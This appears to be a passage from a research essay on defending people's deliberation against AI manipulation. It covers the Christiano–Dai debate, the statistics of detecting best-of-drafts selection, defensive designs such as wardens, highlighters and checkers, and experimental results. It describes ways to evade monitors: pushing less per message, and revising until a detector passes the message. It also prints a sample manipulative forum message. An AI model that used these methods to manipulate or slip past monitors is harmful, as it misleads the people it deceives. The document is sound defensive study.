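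The last assumption matters a lot in practice because the proof protects X″ but not X′. The woman may still believe a misleading story, and if she does her own shopping, she will choose what to eat based on what she believes. To get the theorem's full protection, she would have to let the adviser act on its estimate of her considered view even when she disagreed with it.

Even if every assumption holds, the trade body can still deprive the adviser of evidence, though it can't steer the adviser's estimate. Christiano added that if the message changes X′ in a predictable direction, the adviser will know that X′ has become less informative about X.

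An attacker that wants things to stay as they are could succeed just by keeping the adviser uncertain. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the woman's considered view would be to give up meat, and will suggest a new diet only if that figure rises above 50. Without interference, a month of her own thinking would move the figure to either 80 or zero, with equal probability. If the trade body floods the forum until the adviser can learn nothing from her opinions, the figure stays at 40. The average is 40 in both cases, as the theorem requires, but the chance that she gets the suggestion falls from one half to zero.

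### Picking the best of four messages

Christiano used a simple attack to show how a defender might notice manipulation over time. The attacker drafts a few messages that a person might plausibly write, then sends the one that pushes hardest toward the conclusion the attacker wants. Each message is natural on its own. If the attacker chose among the drafts at random, the conversation would lead somewhere the target would endorse, but consistently choosing the draft most useful to the attacker makes the errors in the messages add up.

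Suppose the drafts' effects follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. An honest person's messages then push the woman toward meat as often as away from it. If the attacker writes four drafts and sends the most effective one, the average push is 1.03.

| Messages sent | Attacker's average total push | Typical chance spread for an honest sender | Ratio |
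|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.00 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 3.16 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 30.9 | 5.48 | 5.6 |

The attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of messages, while the spread due to chance grows only with the square root of that number. A single message therefore provides almost no evidence of manipulation. After ten messages, the attacker's average total is 10.3, which an honest sender would reach only about six times in 10,000. If the adviser raised an alarm at a total of 6.3, or two standard deviations, it would wrongly flag about 2 percent of honest senders and catch about 96 percent of these attackers.

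Attackers could respond by pushing less in each message. If the trade body chose between only two drafts, its average push would be 0.56, and ten messages usually wouldn't trigger the alarm. To stay below two standard deviations over n messages, it has to keep its total push under 2√n. Over 1,000 messages that allows a total of 63, or about 0.06 per message. This kind of monitoring slows the attacker, but a patient attacker can still move the woman a long way.

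A more basic problem is that the alarm relies on honest messages averaging zero. Suppose conditions on chicken farms really have improved, and most of the evidence favors the trade body. Ten messages from an honest and well-informed person might then also push the woman by an average of 1.03 each, and the adviser would see the same total of 10.3 in both cases. The unsent drafts would reveal the difference, since the attacker discarded three less useful drafts for every one it sent, but the adviser never sees them. The honest messages would vary slightly more in strength, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.7, but ten messages are too few to show this reliably, and the attacker could imitate the wider spread.

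Christiano recognized that a defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but may not be able to tell whether a message is suspiciously persuasive or good reasoning leads to the same conclusion. He thought this difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the user and her AI don't, or when the user wants to defer to a process that involves other people. Otherwise, her AI could study the evidence for itself, work out how far an honest discussion should move her, and notice if a message moves her further than that.

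That exception often applies to questions about values. The woman joined the forum partly to hear from people with experience she lacks, such as farmers who keep hens and people who gave up meat ten years ago. If the trade body collects accounts from 40 farmers and posts the ten most reassuring, the adviser needs some idea of what the other 30 said. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't provide that, but the adviser could look for independent surveys of farmers or ask some farmers itself.

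### Errors that neither side can detect

Dai had in mind a harder case, in which an attacker imitates an ordinary conversation about philosophy or about what one should do, and uses AI to steer it toward a chosen conclusion. The conversation might include a false philosophical claim that neither the target nor the target's AI can recognize as false. He argued that they could reliably recognize such claims only after solving "metaphilosophy", the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he describes solving it as understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. He also argues that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for us.

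Anyone can check a mathematical proof step by step, and it doesn't matter whether its author wanted the theorem to be true. But if the trade body argues that animals can't be wronged because they can't make agreements, there is no comparable procedure the defender could use to settle whether the argument works.

An error that neither side can see can still favor the attacker, who needs to know only whether the argument persuades, not whether it is sound. Under the assumptions of Christiano's theorem, the adviser could still cope without finding the error. It would know that someone had selected the argument for its persuasiveness, and it would give the argument less weight. To decide how much less, it would need to know how often persuasive arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. People can learn this for weather forecasts or investment advice, where results eventually come in, but moral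 philosophy has no agreed record of past errors to learn from.

General progress in AI may not close this gap. In the interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought asks Dai whether the philosophical and strategic competence of frontier AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, math and science. If it does, an attacker and a defender could be equally capable, but both much better at predicting what will persuade people than at judging whether it should persuade them. This would favor the attacker, which needs only the prediction.

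By the end of the exchange, Christiano saw that he and Dai had partly been discussing different situations. He had been thinking of people who are attacked while going about their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of people who must rely on one another to answer hard questions even though some of them sabotage the process. Christiano suggested that people in Dai's situation might tell their AIs not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good. He also expected humanity to put off most moral deliberation until the most dangerous period of AI development was over. He worried more that people would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's 2025 list of concerns that he has tried to make clear to others, still includes intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

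### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano's optimism about defense is related to the "strategy-stealing assumption", a broader idea he set out in 2019. Suppose an AI whose goals people don't share controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people control the other 99 percent. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, by symmetry they should end up with 99 percent of the influence.

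The term comes from game theory. A group wouldn't have to spy on a rival, because its own AI would look for good strategies using methods as powerful as the rival's. The parity argument about manipulation similarly assumes that if the attacker's AI can discover that a message will mislead the woman, her own AI can discover it too.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, two of which concern persuasion. First, some values may be easier to spread than others, as in the example of the simple ideology. Second, changing what a user wants can redirect an AI whose goal is to do whatever that user wants. People might protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but he thought many would find this too great a sacrifice. He judged that the assumption wasn't really true but was close enough to be a useful starting point.

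It fits deliberation badly. An animal-rights group can copy the trade body's strategy by running an equally good campaign for the opposite conclusion, but the woman can't, because she has no conclusion to campaign for. Two equally strong campaigns may cancel out and leave her where she started, which isn't necessarily where careful thought would have taken her.

Dai objected that an AI which respects its user's wishes also inherits the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand the complex strategies a rival might use. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where you may know that your opponent's position is improving but can't do anything about it except let your own AI choose all your moves. Christiano replied that the AI would serve the preferences its user would have on reflection, including a preference for staying informed and in control, and that it could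 gather useful resources without the user understanding every step.

Christiano's reply is more convincing about money than about moral judgment. A person who lets an AI manage her investments still owns the profits, but if the woman lets her adviser decide what she should think about meat, she is no longer deliberating. The adviser might correctly predict that another three weeks in the forum would mislead her, yet be unable to explain why in a way she could follow.

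In 2021, Christiano proposed that AIs should compete on people's behalf while people deliberate separately, but he made an exception for persuasion. He wrote that persuasion often doesn't fit cleanly into either activity, since talking to others is a critical part of deliberation and also an opportunity to manipulate them. He thought making AIs do what their users intend wouldn't solve this, and he wasn't sure there was a clean answer.

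The two men still disagreed about how much was at stake. Dai thought that failures of deliberation would very likely reduce the future's potential value by more than half. He included cases in which people are persuaded of bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that 10 percent of the value would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. Both estimates are guesses, but even the lower one led Christiano to rate the problem as about as important as AI alignment, though it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much investment.

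### Natural resistance to manipulation

People also have defenses. Barnes, again drawing on Shulman, argues that our ancestors probably faced strong selection both for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation. People whom strangers could easily talk into acting against their own interests would have left fewer descendants. We should therefore expect few easy ways for an untrusted party to change someone's important actions through short interactions.

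Barnes supports this with the poor record of attempts at extreme persuasion. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War program of mind-control experiments, had little success, although Barnes suspects it wasn't very well run. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, and only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

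The 2026 policy experiments partly support the argument. An unfamiliar AI moved opinions further in one short conversation than one might expect if people have strong natural resistance to persuasion. But the effect was mostly temporary, and changing a survey rating has no consequences for the person. Barnes suggests that many professed beliefs mainly signal group membership, and that these are probably easier to change than the beliefs that guide action but matter less.

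There was also no particular evolutionary pressure to protect careful thinking about values. Trusting the wrong person to share food soon led to hunger, but accepting a bad argument about the moral status of chickens might never have done the believer any harm. Our ancestors also faced only other humans. Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small range of situations, much as image-recognition systems can fail on pictures unlike those in their training data. One commenter replied that explicit reasoning should allow people to notice when their intuitions have gone wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but said that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they want to believe. He doubted that this check would withstand optimization much stronger than humans can manage.

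The evolutionary argument also applies only to brief contact with people we don't trust. Barnes expects friends and partners to have much more influence, and AI companions could gain similar influence. An attacker could persuade someone to trust it more than her other sources and to come back before the effect of a conversation wore off, so it wouldn't need to change her mind permanently in one conversation. After three months of evening conversations, the woman may think of the trade body's system as a friend.

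## What could a defensive AI do for someone who is deliberating?

Suppose the woman's AI adviser detects signs that her new friend in the forum has an agenda. It could warn her privately, mark the manipulative phrases in the friend's posts, check the friend's claims, argue against them, rewrite the posts before she reads them, or find her something better to read. These designs need different information and leave different decisions to her. Researchers have built a few of them. Many of the others appear in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by the research organization Forethought about tools that near-term AI could make possible.

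### A private adviser

The "warden" that Wachowiak and colleagues built reads the whole conversation between a person and another AI, but not the other AI's private reasoning. After each message from the other AI, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a note that the other AI can't see. It can't block or rewrite anything, so the person still reads every message and makes the decision.

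The warden is an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. It should step in when it sees tactics such as false urgency or guilt, suspicious claims, pressure that grows after the person resists, or signs that the person is being swayed "inappropriately". It should stay silent if the request looks routine, the person is coping, or its concerns are speculative. In each note, the warden rates the risk as medium or high and gives a warning of two or three sentences with one concrete action. For example, when a simulated broker kept pushing an inferior fund, the warden told the investor to stick to expected-value calculations.

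The warden could give that advice because the payoffs were known, so it could work out which fund was better. This is rarely possible for questions about values. In a hiring exercise, which called for more judgment, an honest AI consultant raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference for them. The warden treated this as an attempt to overturn the decision, but someone who is deliberating needs to hear such doubts.

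The rule against speculation creates another gap, because an adviser that follows it may never speak up about a slow campaign. The woman's adviser would have to warn her about a pattern even when no single post looks suspicious.

An adviser can also watch the user instead of the attacker. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on personal decision aids describes "guardian angels" that run on top of someone's email, chats and documents. They look for common mistakes and signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset. Depending on how serious the problem looks, the system does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a gentle question, gives an explicit warning, or, if the user has allowed it, alerts someone the user trusts. Such a system could notice that the woman is about to announce at one in the morning that she has changed her mind, even if it hadn't identified the trade body as an attacker.

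A related design is a reflection coach, which mostly listens, asks questions, and helps the user separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. It could help her state her own reasons before anyone else suggests reasons to her. But it would use a detailed psychological profile, which Forethought suggests encrypting and storing on her device.

### Highlighting manipulative tactics

A highlighter marks the manipulative parts of a text and explains them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics describes one that works on anything the user reads. It breaks the text into explicit and implied claims, retrieves the cited works, and runs classifiers for problems such as loaded language, insinuation and selective quotation. It then estimates how serious each problem is and chooses which are worth showing. The reader sees underlined phrases with one-line explanations,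 and can open the details or hide a whole category.

This would take a lot of computation. Forethought imagines someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and a system that calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per call. An hour of reading would then use 3 million tokens, which would cost at least $1 at late-2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with better models.

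Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a highlighter for chatbot conversations. A small tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicks on the reply, the tool highlights the phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may be working on her, and describes the hidden motive it may serve. A separate summary, in the style of a nutrition label, shows how many replies used a tactic. The interface interrupts the user once, after the third reply, and after that she decides when to look. An earlier version kept a running list of every tactic beside the chat, but the researchers dropped it after 12 trial users found it overwhelming and rarely opened it.

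However, DISARM doesn't detect manipulation. The researchers made the manipulating chatbot choose its tactic and motive before writing each reply, and DISARM displays those choices, which a real attacker wouldn't provide. When two of the researchers tried to label tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.35 and 0.49, depending on what they were labeling. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11.

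A better classifier could probably improve on that, but the disagreement between the two researchers is harder to fix. If careful people can't agree on whether a sentence is manipulative, there are no reliable labels to train a classifier on. The warden avoided some of this problem because it could give useful advice about a fund without correctly naming the broker's tactic.

### Checking facts and arguments

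A checker assesses whether claims are true and whether conclusions follow from them. The best-known version in use is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and X shows a note if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) finds that other major platforms are adopting similar systems, and treats them as alternatives to top-down fact-checking. Forethought proposes extending the idea to the whole web. AI would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so a note could appear before people have voted on it.

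Requiring broad agreement makes sense for factual corrections, but it would exclude many of the notes the woman most needs. Readers who disagree about whether chickens matter may also disagree about whether a note on chicken suffering is helpful. Shared notes also don't cover private conversations.

Tarsney proposes defensive systems that assess how misleading individual AI-generated statements are and add notes with relevant context. In his car advertisement example, the note might mention the rival's safety award. Developers could train such a system by rewarding notes that move readers' beliefs toward those that people reach after a long inquiry. Collecting data on those beliefs would be expensive, but Tarsney thinks developers might need to do it only once per generation of AI. Readers would see both the original statement and the note, and could reject either.

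Other checkers target particular weak points. Forethought describes a button that compares a claim with the exact passage it cites, and a system that traces a claim through its citations to the original data. An argument checker would list the premises and test each step, and might flag a word that changes meaning halfway through. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) gives that example and notes that a person may be able to confirm such an error once she is shown it, even if she couldn't have found it herself. This makes argument checking more promising than a verdict she has to take on trust, though it can't help with philosophical errors that the checker can't recognize.

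### Arguing the other side

A defensive AI could also argue against whatever the attacker says. It would look for the strongest reply to each message and show it to the woman, who would judge between the two. AI researchers have proposed a more formal version called debate, in which two similar AIs argue for different answers to a set question before a human judge. Tarsney distinguishes debate from defensive systems, which would respond to misleading statements from any AI on any subject, often with a single reply that the other AI never answers.

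Tarsney thinks the honest side has a natural advantage in such contests. An AI can lead someone toward the view she would reach with good information just by giving her that information, while a deceiver has to work against her reasoning and keep its falsehoods consistent. The argument is weaker against those who mislead without lying. A trade body that posted only accurate, carefully chosen facts would have no falsehoods to keep consistent.

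The counter-arguing AI can also become a source of influence. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* warns that both sides in a debate might manipulate the judge. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment with 480 people in Japan that included a companion agent able to counter each of a persuading agent's statements. People tended to conform when their AI companion was persuaded. An attacker might therefore get further by winning over the woman's AI than by arguing with her.

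Constant opposition would also distort the question. If the trade body defends meat and her adviser always attacks it, she may never consider eating less of it or buying it elsewhere. A briefing would suit her better. In Forethought's version, an AI asks what the user is deciding and what matters to her, then sets out the options, the main uncertainties, and who stands to gain from each outcome. She can expand any part, or change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Because the briefing starts from her question instead of the attacker's latest post, it can include considerations the attacker would never mention.

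### Rewriting messages

Another AI could restate messages before she reads them, keeping the meaning but removing flattery, emotive wording and rhetorical tricks. It could rewrite every message or only those that a detector has flagged. One reason to use a weaker model for this is that it is less likely to be skilled at manipulation. She would still judge the content herself, but she would see only the restated version unless the system also offered the original.

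Rewriting a message undoes some of the attacker's selection. If the trade body drafts a thousand versions of the same point and posts the most effectively worded one, a plain restatement removes most of the advantage it gained. But if the drafts make different points, the restatement keeps the chosen point. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers this defense for employees who work with an untrustworthy AI and predicts that it will be very ineffective against deception and rational persuasion, since these depend on what a message means.

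That is a serious limitation, because the AI that beat the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had instructions to persuade with information, and paraphrasing alone would leave that information in place. A rewriter that also shortened each reply could reduce the number of claims, but then it would have to choose which ones she sees.

A model could also rewrite the woman's own messages before sending them, which would give the trade body's system less information about her mood and habits. The messages would still reveal what she is worried about, which is probably more useful to an attacker.

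### Choosing what she reads

Recommendation systems usually select posts that keep people on a platform. Forethought describes a system that selects what people will later be glad to have read. It gathers material from several sources and predicts its value to a user from her behavior, ratings she gives a few days later, and occasional interviews. She can also make requests, such as for something that will challenge her. She chooses what to read from the feed, but she doesn't see what the system left out.

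Delayed ratings should help against posts that people enjoy at first but regret the next day. They work less well against lasting changes in values. If the trade body persuades the woman that her doubts were silly, she may sincerely rate its posts as the most worthwhile she saw that month, and the system will show her more like them. Asking for ratings even later wouldn't solve this.

### One message, three defenses

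Suppose the trade body's system, posing as an ordinary member of the forum, sends her this message:

> You've thought about this more honestly than anyone else here. My cousin kept hens for thirty years and lost the farm last spring when the orders dried up. Last year's audit found that 94 percent of farms met the welfare standard. If the birds' welfare is good, there's nothing to feel guilty about.

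The audit is real, but it covered only farms that volunteered for it, and the standard sets a low minimum. The cousin doesn't exist.

| Part of the message | Highlighter | Fact and argument checker | Paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for her honesty | Marks it as flattery | Finds nothing to check | Removes it |
| The cousin's farm | Marks it as an emotional appeal | Can't confirm or refute it | Keeps the event in flatter words |
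| The 94 percent figure | Probably misses the problem | Confirms the figure and adds that the farms volunteered | Keeps it |
| "Welfare is good" | May miss the change of meaning | Points out that meeting a minimum isn't the same as living well | Keeps it |

The checker does best here because the message depends mainly on a misleading statistic. But it leaves the praise in place, which may make her less inclined to read the checker's note. The highlighter would mark the cousin's story the same way even if it came from a real farmer whose experience deserved some weight. The paraphraser might make the message worse. A weak model could shorten "met the welfare standard" to "treats its hens well", which would hide the weak step in the argument.

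None of the three would show that an AI invented the cousin, or that it chose this message from many drafts. Tarsney's "extreme transparency" rules are meant to supply some of that information by requiring AI-generated content to identify the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the model's full, unedited output. Readers and their defensive AIs could look these up, perhaps through a code attached to the text. The prompt for this message would show that someone had told an AI to talk the woman out of her doubts.

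These rules would probably help her adviser more than they would help her directly, because telling people about the bank's financial interest made no difference in the fund experiment. They would also be hard to enforce. Tarsney doubts that a hidden watermark could carry so much information in a few sentences, and prefers that AI companies keep records of what their models produce. That could work while a few companies control the capable models. But a trade body running an open model on its own computers could leave the label off.

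### Practicing against AI-discovered techniques

Most of these designs look for tactics that people already know about. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* proposes using AI to find new ones first:

1. In a secure setting, developers train a persuader AI to convince people of statements that the developers know to be true or false.
2. An analyzer AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms that people can understand and check.
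3. Developers use these descriptions to train people to resist the techniques, and to train detector AIs to recognize them.
4. The persuader tries again, this time against people who have the detectors' help. The cycle continues until it stops finding new techniques.

Developers would then release the detectors but not the persuader. They would repeat the process for each new generation of AI, much as security teams look for flaws in software before criminals do.

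The results could show, for example, that a certain structure appears three times as often in arguments for false conclusions as in arguments for true ones. If someone who was evenly split about a claim then met an argument for it with that structure, and had no other new evidence, she should lower her estimate that the claim is true from 50 percent to 25 percent. Another goal of the proposal is to identify techniques that work much better for true conclusions than for false ones, such as deductive reasoning, so that developers can train AI advisers to favor them.

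The main objection to the search is that it produces working methods of manipulation. People can't practice resisting a technique without learning what it is, and some of them may use it. Detectors could protect people without explaining every technique, but an attacker with access to a detector could keep revising a message until it passed. The proposal compares the search to "gain of function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and acknowledges that techniques might leak before the defenses are ready.

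How much this matters depends on what attackers could find by themselves. A trade body can already train a system on thousands of conversations, so it gains little from a published technique that it would soon discover this way. Keeping a record of a technique that only the most capable AI could find is much more dangerous. So it seems sensible to start with cheap models and well-known tactics.

The method also needs statements that the developers know to be true or false, which rules out most questions about values. Practice on history and science could still teach the woman to notice when a word changes meaning, a skill she could use when thinking about meat, but it wouldn't teach her how much weight to give a farmer's livelihood. According to the proposal, its detectors would also miss tactical silence, where an AI undermines a group by never mentioning anything good about it.

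### Advising, altering and blocking

These designs take different amounts of control from the person they protect. An AI that advises adds something to a message but still shows her the original. One that alters messages changes them before she sees them, and one that blocks messages keeps them from her altogether.

The difference matters most when the defensive AI is wrong. If the checker's note about the audit is mistaken, she still has the post and can look up the audit. If a paraphraser drops an important qualification, she will find out only if she asks for the original. If a filter blocks a real farmer's story, she may never know the story existed unless the filter keeps a list of what it blocked. A recommendation system resembles advice in that she can ignore anything it offers, but it comes close to blocking the posts it leaves out.

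Advice from a defensive AI can fail because it depends on the user's judgment, which the attacker is trying to influence. The user may read a warning, agree with it, and still be swayed by the attacker's message. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings make people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they ought to leave. They recommend a range of responses, from tools for questioning the chatbot to clear ways of ending the conversation.

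Even advice can be imposed on people. Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism". It responds to misleading speech with more speech instead of a ban, but if the law required notes on AI-generated content, speakers couldn't omit them and readers couldn't avoid them. He finds this much less objectionable if the notes appear on all such content and developers train the system only to be helpful in its users' judgment. He would worry more about a government or company that attached notes only to views it disliked.

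How much control the woman gives up therefore depends partly on who chose the settings. If she tells her adviser to paraphrase posts from strangers and keep the originals one click away, she may lose less control than she would to compulsory notes. For questions about values, advice is the better default, because she can still hear an argument even if her adviser has misjudged it. Blocking makes more sense for threats and attempts at fraud, because they give her no reason to think differently about hens.

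## Do defensive assistants protect people in experiments?

Researchers have tested several of these designs on people, mostly in 2026. Most of the defenses reduced the attacker's influence, some by half or more, but labels that only identify a message as AI-written did not reduce it. Far fewer experiments checked whether a defense also discouraged people from taking good advice, which it sometimes did.

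### The warden experiment

The best evidence on private advisers comes from the experiment in which Wachowiak and colleagues tested their warden on 120 people. Each person discussed four decisions, each with a different AI assistant: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, which business plan to pitch to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. Two of the assistants, chosen at random, had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, and the other two were honest. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and the rest had none.

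The attackers' success rate fell from 65.4 to 30.4 percent overall, but the drop varied by task. It was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file-access task, 38 in the board pitch and 19 in the hiring task, where it was too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. Comparing two job candidates takes more judgment than the other tasks, in which the warden could point to something definite, such as a fund's expected return or the fact that a simple website project doesn't need access to someone's whole home folder.

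When assistants were honest, the warden reduced right choices by 8.6 points on average, but this effect also varied widely between tasks. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as manipulation, and encouraged people who were already worried about the worst case. In the file-access task, people who heeded a needless warning usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file, so they lost little. In the board pitch, the warden moved people toward the better choice even when the assistant was honest.

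Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, in which an AI also played the person. The warden cut the attackers' success from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but it also reduced the success of honest assistants by 14.8 percentage points. A warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting did almost as well as one that matched the attacker, with attackers succeeding 13.5 percent of the time rather than 10.8 percent.

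This is encouraging, since much of the theoretical argument assumes that the defender needs to be as capable as the attacker. For these tasks it apparently doesn't, probably because noticing that a request is excessive is much easier than inventing a good excuse for it. The experiment with people also supports this, since its warden ran on an older and weaker model than the attacker. But the simulations are a poor guide to how people respond to warnings, because the simulated people followed the warden's advice against attackers far more closely than real people did.

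### When is a warden worth having?

A warden helps in manipulative conversations and does some harm in honest ones, so its value depends on how common manipulation is. Let p be the share of conversations in which the other party is manipulative. In the experiment with people, the warden prevented 35.0 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoiled 8.6 good decisions per 100 honest ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, it does more good than harm when

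35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

So p must be greater than 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20 percent. The same calculation with the simulation's figures gives about 40 percent.

The two errors often won't be equally harmful. If a manipulated decision is k times as harmful as spoiling a good one, the threshold for the experiment with people becomes 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0k).

| Cost of a manipulated decision, relative to a spoiled good one | Threshold from the experiment with people | Threshold from the simulation |
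|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% | 57% |
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| 5 times as much | 5% | 12% |
| 20 times as much | 1% | 3% |

A warden is therefore easy to justify for someone giving an unfamiliar program access to their files, where one mistake could be very harmful. It is harder to justify in the forum where the woman discusses meat. Suppose one in 50 conversations there is with someone like the trade body. In 1,000 conversations, the warden would prevent about 7 manipulated decisions and spoil about 84 good ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, it would break even only if it spoiled about 0.7 good decisions per 100 honest conversations. She could improve this ratio by turning the warden on only for strangers who keep returning to the same conclusion, since manipulation is presumably more common among them.

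These thresholds are rough. The experiment included only 240 conversations with honest assistants, so the true loss from false alarms could plausibly be close to zero or twice the measured 8.6 points. If it were twice as large, the 20 percent threshold would rise to 33 percent. The figures also come from a single warden with a simple prompt, and Wachowiak and colleagues plan to train dedicated models that raise fewer false alarms.

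### Highlighting tactics with the attacker's help

Smith and colleagues found an even larger effect with DISARM, their tool for highlighting manipulation by chatbots. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as managing money. The chatbot always had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering the person toward high-risk decisions. On a 100-point scale, people with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot promoted. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

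DISARM got its information about tactics and motives from the attacking model, so the experiment tests what a highlighter could do with access to the attacker's plan. Smith and colleagues piloted a classifier that used only the text, and its labels barely agreed with those of human annotators.

It is also hard to tell which part of DISARM helped. Users learned the chatbot's tactics and hidden motive, and they also received a general notice that it could be manipulative. They didn't need to confront the chatbot to resist it. They disputed what it said in about 28 percent of their messages, challenged its motives in fewer than 5 percent, and went along with it in about 40 percent. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so someone who learned to distrust all chatbots would have looked perfectly protected.

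The warden worked even though AI systems are bad at labeling tactics, because it could give useful advice without identifying the tactic correctly. In the simulations, the attackers' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the content of the advice.

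Some of the effect may also have come from suspicion, since people who know a security adviser is watching may be more careful whatever it tells them. Wachowiak and colleagues couldn't separate this from the effect of the advice in their experiment with people.

Other tests of detectors also suggest that manipulation is easier to catch when a factual standard is available. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested detectors on conversations between AI assistants and simulated users. When the detectors gave a yes-or-no verdict, they almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73 percent of the malicious ones. Flagging anything that scored above a low threshold on a 10-point scale cut the miss rate to 20 percent. Detection was most accurate for financial decisions and less accurate for social relationships and ethical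 choices, such as whether to report misconduct at work.

In *Proactive Defense* (2025), Volkova, Dupree and colleagues asked language models to identify 23 persuasion techniques in synthetic texts. The models were good at spotting appeals to authority and fear. They were very poor at spotting attempts to distract from the issue or to question someone's reputation, and several scored below 0.2 out of a possible 1 on these. Appeals to fear often contain telltale words, but recognizing a distraction requires knowing what the discussion should have been about.

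### An imperfect detector that still helped

A detector can make many mistakes and still be useful. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested one on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot followed a script with ten manipulative moves, such as flattering the user or raising a topic the user hadn't asked about. The detector, a separate AI, checked each reply. In some conditions, when it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and asked the user to think again.

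The AI's judgments differed from the script about 20 percent of the time. Among people who could dismiss the warnings, nearly a third of the warnings came after replies that weren't scripted to be manipulative. Even so, these people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for people without the dog. The clearest example was a hotel with worse ratings and a higher price than its rival, which was chosen by half of the people without the dog but only 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings.

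Two more demanding versions didn't do better. When people had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, they followed the manipulative recommendations 63.0 percent of the time. People who instead had a lesson about manipulation before the conversation followed them about 60 percent of the time. Neither rate was reliably different from the rate with no defense, though with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

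The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognizing manipulation. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and the group that resisted best flagged few more than the unprotected group. Resisting manipulation without recognizing it may be good enough when choosing a hotel, but someone deliberating about her values needs to understand what is wrong with an argument, and rejecting a suggestion because of a warning doesn't give her that understanding.

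The measure of success also favors caution. In eight of the ten decisions, people either accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion, and a suggestion that comes with flattery may still be good. The measure left out decisions that followed ordinary replies, so it couldn't show whether false alarms made people reject useful advice.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest defense is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though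 94.6 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites other studies in which people rated messages less favorably when they thought an AI wrote them. But a message can still persuade people who rate it less favorably. A label also does little if people already know what it tells them. In an experiment with 1,500 UK adults, reported in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), at least 98 percent of every group knew they were talking to an AI, including the group without a label.

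That experiment tested the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. A chatbot arguing for a policy moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. A third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, moved only 6.3 points. Seeing the instructions also made people argue back more, which fits Tomaino's finding that AI persuades partly because people don't bother to argue with it.

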